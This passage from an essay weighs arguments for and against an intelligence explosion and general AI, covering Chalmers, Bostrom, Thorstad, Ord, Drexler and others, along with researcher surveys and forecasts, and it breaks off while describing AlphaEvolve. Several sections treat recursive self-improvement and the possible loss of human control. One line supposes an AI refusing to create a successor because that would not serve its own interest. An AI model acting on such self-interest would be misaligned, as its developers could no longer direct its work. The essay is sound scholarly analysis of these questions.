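Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't invent the computer.

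Both complaints seem right. One remarkable man is very weak evidence for a claim about dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers could drop "intelligence" and talk only about the ability to design AI, as he does elsewhere in the paper, but he would still need evidence that the ability keeps growing.

Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is more quantitative:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

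Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant human effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. This exponential growth requires recalcitrance to be inversely proportional to capacity. If the AI then supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its own intelligence I, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth.

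Thorstad answers that both historical assumptions are false. The human research effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant, and intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

Correcting for the rise in research effort changes Bostrom's result surprisingly little. If density doubled every two years over that period, both density and its absolute rate of increase rose about three-millionfold, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Recalcitrance, as Bostrom defines it, still fell by a factor of more than 100,000, and his formula would still give hyperbolic growth.

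Thorstad therefore needs his other correction, which assumes that each doubling of hardware adds only one equal step of intelligence. On that assumption, the same history shows that each step became 18 times as hard, and the explosion disappears. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of scale. Chalmers had already noted that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it, and he asked for a measure that matched people's intuitions. But intuition isn't much help in choosing a scale. The useful measure is how much faster or better each system does the research that produces the next.

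Thorstad also examines the ways Bostrom says recalcitrance might be low. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that an AI might improve suddenly by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it. But no single person has read it all, and language models gained much of their ability by reading more than any person could. That took several years and a lot of human help, so the example supports large gains from new knowledge more than it supports sudden ones. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, which Thorstad fairly describes as restating the hope without giving evidence for it.

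### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) give the main reply to Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and avoids many of the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

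Thorstad leaves room for the weak version, saying that diminishing research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is much stronger against a thousandfold rise in intelligence than against a few years' worth of AI progress happening in one year.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. They argue that better AI also means more AI researchers, so progress can still accelerate even if problems get harder, provided the research workforce grows fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad's fishing analogy doesn't rule out this acceleration, because a pond that gets harder to fish can still yield more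 fish every day if the number of anglers keeps doubling.

A million copies of an AI may not be worth a million researchers. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a commenter objected that every new human researcher brings different training and ideas, while copies share the same blind spots. One of the two authors replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary engineer who is among the best at her laboratory. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for people less able than Ava, but every copy of her would be as good as the original, and the copies could retrain in different subjects. This reply works well for the first few dozen copies but is less convincing for the ten-thousandth.

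A blunter objection is that nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), every experiment designed to test the idea has produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. This is good evidence that the systems tested so far could not sustain runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because Good's argument applies only to machines that design AI better than people do. But defenders who rely on such a threshold should say where it is, so that others can check whether an explosion follows when a system crosses it.

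### How fast the generations must come

In Yudkowsky's example, AIs keep doubling their own speed, and infinitely many generations fit into four years because the time between generations keeps shrinking. Chalmers adds a 10% gain in intelligence per generation, but this gain has little to do with that result.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this holds generally. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes a year, ten years contain ten generations, so the total improvement would be finite even if every machine were a thousand times better than the last.

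This condition is hard to see in many models of self-improvement because they use smooth equations, which have no separate generations. These models also leave out an intermediate kind of growth. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where A is the capability of the AI. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A outgrows any exponential curve but stays finite at every date. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end, most likely when developers can't shorten the generation time any further. They still need time to train and test each new model.

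*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) modifies Good's loop so that ideas arrive at random. Suppose each idea makes the AI 10% more capable, ideas arrive at a rate proportional to its capability, and the first takes a year on average. The average waits are 1, 1/1.1, 1/1.1² years and so on, which add up to 11 years, so infinitely many ideas arrive in an average of 11 years. If greater capability doesn't make ideas arrive faster, they keep arriving at an average of one a year and growth is only exponential. In the paper's model, the timing also stays hard to predict, because the uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time left as the explosion approaches.

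Walsh's remaining argument is about speed. He borrows Vinge's example of a dog and says that thinking faster would not teach it chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment, that IQ tests reward speed, and that some people missing much of their brain have near-normal abilities. He thinks the dog might learn to play decently if its trainers had thousands of years, which seems optimistic. But Chalmers already treats speed and intelligence as separate, so his argument holds even if Walsh is right. A fast dog is also the wrong comparison for a fast AI researcher, who can already do the work and would finish it sooner.

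A more serious limit on speed is the time that experiments take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who choose which hypothesis to test next. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, defines their intelligence as β, the chance that they pick the best available hypothesis instead of picking at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

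β + (1 − β)r

A researcher with a β of 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, and less than five times as fast when a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. In the simulations, even a perfect chooser took 902 time units to finish when every test was slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

The ceiling comes partly from how Luuk set up the model. Its researchers can choose better tests, but they can't invent quicker ones or work out the answer from existing data, both of which clever scientists do. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who expects a superintelligence to transform medicine in a week. It is less of an obstacle to an explosion in AI software, because Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error.

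### Whether intelligence is one thing that can grow

All these models represent intelligence or capability as a single number. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence underlies the ARC tests, rejected this in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, bodies and surroundings, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope. He also said that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a more powerful brain would achieve little without a better civilisation around it, and added that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead unexceptional lives.

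Chollet added that self-improving systems, such as science, already exist and don't explode. Researchers build better instruments and train more researchers, but he thought their exponentially growing effort had produced only steady progress.

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He accepted that no mind is perfectly general, but argued that humans are far more general than chimpanzees, since humans have walked on the Moon without having evolved to do so. He also rejected Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems are patternless noise. The real world has plenty of patterns, so a method that is good at finding them can do better across real-world problems.

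Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about generality. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home has access to the same civilisation as the children there but doesn't learn algebra, so the brain must account for a large part of the difference. Chollet's example of science is harder to dismiss. One possible answer is that science has never improved scientists' brains, so its feedback loop has always run through the same slow component, whereas AI research would improve the researchers themselves. This difference is real, but it shows only that the record of science may be a poor guide to AI, not that an intelligence explosion will happen.

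Chalmers tried to avoid the problem with an argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. His argument needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, which lets better programmers create still better ones. It also needs other important abilities to improve with that capacity. He calls the possibility that they won't a correlation obstacle. For example, machines might become much better at programming without getting better at diplomacy or anything else people care about.

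He thinks the correlations will be strong enough to make an explosion interesting, partly because a superb designer could build a separate system for each ability. That is plausible for abilities a developer can test quickly, such as proving theorems, but much less so for wisdom, which nobody knows how to score. Ord sees a similar gap in recent models. Many of them measure how efficiently AI uses computing, and he says these describe an efficiency explosion, while a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

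### What might stop people, or machines, from going on

Chalmers's last category, manifestation obstacles, covers the defeaters, which could leave the capacity to create superintelligence unused. Some are circumstances, such as wars, disasters and shortages of energy or money. Prinz (2013) objects to Chalmers's reasoning on other grounds too, but thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity.

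Other defeaters are motivational. People might lose interest in further development or outlaw it, and an AI+ might decide that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its own interest. Chalmers considers these the most likely reasons an explosion would not happen, ahead of diminishing returns. But he doubts that prevention would last. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not ban the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. The AI researchers described the same problem in 2026 when they complained that no company would stop unilaterally.

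### What AI researchers think of the argument

Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times about a version of the argument. They ran their first survey in 2016 and published it in 2017. It went to people who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. According to the argument in the survey, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

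In that survey, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, meaning a probability above 60%, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and 54% of those who answered the question gave the argument at least an even chance. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the share was again a little over half. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than took each survey.

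Opinion therefore hardly moved between 2016 and 2023, although AI changed a great deal. The latest of these surveys is now three years old. Not all the sceptics in 2016 rejected superintelligence. The median respondent that year gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level, but a 50% chance within thirty. Chalmers counts thirty years as "soon after", so many of these researchers could have doubted an explosion and still found his third premise fairly plausible.

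Experts in the survey disagreed about what would follow even on the assumption that AI had replaced nearly all human researchers. Walsh and Thorstad are also willing to grant human-level machines but deny that a runaway would follow. The argument therefore depends most on the third premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers offers little evidence for that thesis beyond Turing. The second premise requires one improvement on a method that already works, while the third requires dozens in a row, each about as large as the last. An actual explosion would also require the improvements to come faster and faster.

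## Whether general AI can be built

Good and Chalmers both start from a machine at least as capable as a person, and some critics doubt that anyone will ever build one. A few say general AI is impossible in principle. Others say it is possible in principle but would take more time and data to build than anyone could ever have. The most common claim is only that present methods won't produce it.

Public debate often confuses whether general AI is possible with whether language models will lead to it. Even Marcus thinks superintelligence may arrive someday, though "most likely not this decade". Flaws in language models don't show that general AI is impossible, and language models may still fall short of it even if an impossibility proof contains a mistake.

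### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. If a system can handle ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, there is a true statement it cannot prove. This "Gödel sentence" amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". A consistent system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

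The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism, which Raatikainen defines as the view that the mind is in some sense equivalent to a finite computing machine or a formal system. Lucas reasoned that any such machine has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove but that a person can see is true, so the person is not that machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose later gave his own version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in four steps:

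1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F did not capture all my reasoning.

The usual reply is that people can see only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove that too. To assert the sentence itself, a person would have to know that the system is consistent. A program that captured all of a mathematician's reasoning would be far too complicated for anyone to check, and mathematicians can't take their own consistency for granted. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

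The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists several other objections. Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which machine. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that his mind is inferior to theirs.

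Turing had already given a shorter answer, which *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes. He said the argument works only if the machine never makes mistakes, and that intelligence doesn't require this. His answer fits language models well, since they make many errors. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks, because those tasks don't require it to recognize its own Gödel sentence.

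### The argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that general AI is impossible, but they do not claim that the mind is non-physical. They say that computers can only run programs that implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain a good enough model of a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, as people do. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say a machine can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather.

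Their main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. They borrow a bet from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once is left with 90% of what they had. After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with $100 has about 52 cents, while the average is over $13,000 because a few players are very lucky.

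Machine learning relies on averages too. Developers adjust a program until its average error on a sample is low, and they expect a similar error on new cases. The mathematics supports this expectation only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing situations that no sample covers, so good test results don't guarantee good performance later.

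They consider two theoretical replies. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. They answer that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, as it could any physical system. They answer that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings.

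Both answers seem fair, but neither is much help against the simpler reply that building general AI may not require a model of a brain. Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced brains without one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People cope with office politics without a mathematical model of it, and with no guarantee that their past experience will apply. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program could learn to cope equally well, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that.

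Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and better protection against leaks, leading models scored about 23%, but that figure dates from the test's launch in 2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad benchmark doesn't prove general AI is impossible.

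Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that fresh, hidden test material will show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. The ARC-AGI-3 games come fairly close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra had done very well on them a month before the essay appeared. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games with fixed rules are nothing like open-ended life. It is harder to defend their 2021 argument that AI could not emulate dialogue because speakers' intentions keep shifting, since GPT-4.5 has now passed for human in a Turing test, although the conversations lasted only a few minutes.

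### The intractability proof

The best-known claim that general AI is infeasible in practice comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, which makes general AI possible in principle. But they say they have proved that learning it from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

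They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves slightly more like a human than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in s. If people might do two of eight possible things, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

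The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver sees examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could give it these examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
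3. They could run the method many times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any of them clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, it almost certainly doesn't.
4. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is none, Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist either.

"Intractable" means the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the time doubled with every extra bit, going from 20 bits to 100 would multiply it by about 10^24. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations.

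The problem is in step 2, which replaces the records of human behaviour with Perfect-vs-Chance data. The method then has to work on any data that a fast program could generate, including data that look like encrypted messages. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about humans. If the proof worked, it would also show that no machine could learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

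So the proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, and structure can make a hard problem easy. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives the example of finding a travelling salesman a short route through many cities, which is intractable in general but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle. The same work credits van Rooij with the general point, which she had made in an earlier debate about theories of cognition.

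Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. If people can carry out any algorithm, their behaviour must include some patterns that are too hard to learn. But people can't hold much in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps, which would make those patterns easier to learn. He claims only that nobody has proved that general AI can't be learned. A valid proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to account for learning methods that happen to suit human data.

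Behaving like a person is also different from being as capable as one. Dr. Ingenia's program fails whenever it does something that people wouldn't do, so it would presumably lose marks for proving a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove.

### What language models are said to lack

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the length of training. LeCun and Marcus both deny that more of these three is enough for general AI.

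LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said in a speech in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would come from "world models" and not from language models, according to IT之家's Chinese report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). World models are systems that learn how the world works and can predict the results of their actions. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models.

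The comparison slightly overstates how fast the teenager learns, because the teenager has spent sixteen years learning about the physical world before the first driving lesson. LeCun is still right that robots and cars lag far behind chatbots. But Astra had to work out how each ARC-AGI-3 game responded to its actions, which requires something like a world model, though of a very simple world, so it is hard to argue that language models can't form one at all.

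In the same speech, LeCun granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics. AI research consists largely of those two things, so a system that could never drive a car or tidy a kitchen might still start the process Good described, even though it would fall short of general AI on most definitions.

**Compounding errors.** LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to be unreliable because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so their errors accumulate exponentially, as Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* reports. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

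(1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. But this assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Current models often do, especially if they can run their own code to find errors. METR's time horizons could not have grown from minutes to hours if errors compounded as the formula implies.

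Models still make too many errors for many jobs. In November, Marcus (2026) was still complaining about their reliability in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, though he conceded that "there is an argument that things are improving". Newer models aren't always better. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

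**Memory and continual learning.** Language models don't learn from experience as they work, because using a model doesn't change its internal settings. LeCun makes this complaint in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and Bostrom has made a similar one. Developers can partly get around the problem by letting a model keep notes, and better memory features greatly improved Astra's results on the unfamiliar games. But success at short games is weak evidence that notes can replace what an employee learns over years, which includes skills they couldn't write down.

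**Planning.** In 2025, researchers at Apple tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed on large ones. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a similar result from Tufts University with models that control robots. The best model solved a three-block version 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program solved it 95% of the time. On four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other models never did.

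This is good evidence that conventional programs are better at the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't show that the best language models can't reason through long problems, and the mathematics of late 2026 suggests that they can. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, after an average of about three hours of computing per problem. In November, he wrote in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Such an extraordinary claim needs a stronger source than a newsletter. The proof is reportedly in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Even if the Riemann proof fails and only some of OpenAI's solutions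 hold up, it is hard to argue that these systems only repeat patterns from their training data.

In March 2022, Marcus, a critic of deep learning, wrote in an article that it was hitting a wall. If this was a forecast that AI progress would stall, it was plainly wrong. He now says that companies got past the wall by taking his advice. In an interview described by Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional code, producing the kind of hybrid he had recommended, although "nobody wants to admit it". The code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, leaked in March 2026 and was more than 500,000 lines long. One study estimated that 98.4% of those lines were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out.

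Marcus has a point, since the surrounding code clearly helps. But counting lines of code leaves out the model, whose abilities are in its billions of numerical settings. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC Prize's Standard harness, where both had the same minimal interface, so most of that improvement must have come from the model. Even if present methods won't produce general AI from language models alone, they might produce it through the systems that companies build around those models.

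### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Estimates of when general AI might arrive range from "already" to the next century, partly because people are forecasting different events. By the standards of Chen and his colleagues, general AI had arrived by February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer within a couple of years.

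*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI much more strictly, requiring it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people predict two events, each requiring a single system to pass four specific tests. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about machines that beat human workers on both quality and cost.

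| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school maths exam, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers exam questions, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
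| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. They were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the technology arrives, given how much people disagree about Astra. The institute has separately said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

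Comparing forecasts by similar people helps show how much the definition matters. On Metaculus, the forecast for the harder set of tests is about four years later than for the easier set. The institute's experts and superforecasters, who used the same definition, differ by only three years. The gap of about fifteen years between Metaculus and the superforecasters is harder to explain, because both the people and the definition differ. The much stricter definition probably accounts for a good part of it.

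The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey apparently comes from the word "occupation", which made the respondents asked about occupations think of a much more distant future than the separate group asked about tasks. A real difference between the targets can't explain the gap, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. A single date from such a survey may therefore depend heavily on how the question was worded.

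The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses different milestones, including an automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed a similar event in March 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would grow to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028. This extends the trend well beyond the range that METR can measure reliably, and a long horizon on tidy test tasks may not be enough to replace a programmer. But an automated coder is much closer than the other targets to what Good's argument requires, and it could arrive before experts agree on whether any machine is generally intelligent.

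## Whether narrow systems could produce a singularity

The AI Futures Project's automated coder would be one system doing a broad and difficult job. Some people think an intelligence explosion needs less than that. AI research consists of many jobs, such as designing chips, writing training code and running tests, and no researcher is good at all of them. If a specialized system could do each job, AI might speed up its own development without anybody building a general one. The argument has four steps:

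1. AI research divides into bounded tasks.
2. Specialized systems can learn to do each task.
3. People, or fairly simple software, can pass the results from one system to the next.
4. The research produces better AI, which improves the specialized systems, so progress feeds on itself.

If this works, weak AI, in the common sense of narrow AI, could lead to a singularity. The first step holds for every AI laboratory. The second and third are harder because they have to hold for almost all of the work, including the parts that researchers struggle to describe.

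### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He accepted that AI could cause an intelligence explosion but rejected the usual picture of a single machine that keeps redesigning itself. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. The services are comprehensive when they cover everything people want done, including the development of new services. A company that wanted AI to design spacecraft would use the development services to build and test a system for that task, and would not need a machine that can do anything.

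Drexler argued that recursive improvement happens across the whole research process. Suppose one program finds a better training method. Engineers use it to train a better chip-design program, and the new chips speed up the first program's next search. Neither program has rewritten itself or designed its own successor, but the laboratory now produces better AI faster. Drexler pointed out that human researchers already improve AI in this loosely connected way.

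Drexler could also cite early examples of programs that, by 2017, were searching for better network designs and better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. People still had to define the range of options for each search, and he expected fundamental ideas to depend on people "for some time to come". But he thought automation could greatly speed up research by taking over the routine work of trying out those ideas.

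A general, self-improving agent has no special role in this process. Developers can separate an AI system's learning from its work, even though people do both at once. A self-driving car can run fixed software while its maker collects experience from the whole fleet, trains a better version elsewhere and sends it out as an update. Drexler also noted that a machine able to redesign itself would first have to be good at designing AI. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research straight away. Building it into an autonomous agent would make the system harder to build and test, and he saw no benefit that would make up for this.

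Drexler thought the pace of such research would have no obvious limit but would be "readily controlled", because basic research on algorithms need not affect the outside world and people could supervise the applications. The future he described might therefore include an intelligence explosion without the loss of control that Vinge expected.

His central argument assumes that AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, step by step. The remaining research tasks are human tasks, so AI will make it possible to automate those too. The argument is valid, but anyone who doubts that machines can do everything people do will reject the assumption, and the assumption doesn't imply that *narrow* machines could do it all.

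Drexler's services are also less narrow than they sound. His favourite example is a translation system that might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Such a system has a narrow job but might be able to do many others. He makes a good case that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general agent, but a much weaker one that it doesn't need general ability.

### Networks and people as the parts

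The general intelligence comes from people in two of the routes to the singularity that Vinge described: networks that wake up, and very close links between people and computers. In passages collected by organism.earth, he calls networks and interfaces "more mundane than AI" but still able to lead to the singularity. He thought this kind of progress was happening naturally, mostly without its developers recognizing it. He wrote that with enough networked chips in everyday objects, it might *seem* as if people's artefacts had suddenly woken.

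It is unclear how a computer network could "wake up" and develop a mind. The internet has grown enormously since 1993, and nobody has found signs of a mind in it. Its growth has mainly helped people and programs work together, which is useful but doesn't enable the network itself to design better networks.

Close cooperation between people and computers does offer a mechanism for a singularity, since a researcher with better tools can build still better tools, but the researcher's brain stays the same. Vinge had suggested human–computer chess teams, and for some years after Kasparov's defeat such teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. A person can contribute a lot while the machine has weaknesses the person can make up for, but may eventually become the slowest part of the partnership.

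### Many modules or one mind

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a small team might discover a few deep principles and build a single mind that improved itself far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a huge stock of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each useful for a limited range of things, and that no small team could assemble all of it alone. He expected many groups to develop modules and trade them, and those who shared to outcompete those who didn't. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand.

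Hanson had argued that the world economy might shift to much faster growth, as it had with farming and then with industry, and might double within months or less. He expected much of the economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one machine to improve far faster than the rest.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he later also cited against Chollet. He attributed the gap to a fairly small change in brain design. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

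Each of them was partly right about language models. The models' ability depends on vast amounts of content, as Hanson would have expected, and several large companies have stayed fairly close to each other, with no sign of a small team pulling far ahead. But developers used one fairly simple training method to put that content into single models, rather than assembling it from traded modules, and Cyc's approach was far less successful. Companies also can't plug a skill from one firm's model into another's, although the models can exchange text and code.

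Hanson returned to the subject in 2019 with "How lumpy AI services?", a reply to Drexler listed on the reference page *Comprehensive AI services*. Lumpiness is the right thing to ask about. If AI ability comes in many small lumps, each improvement affects a few services and no one system matters much, but if it comes in a few big lumps, a better general model can improve hundreds of services on the same day.

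### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good test of the narrow route because it has made real improvements to the technology behind it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. The loop then works as follows:

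1. The system picks an earlier program from its database, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
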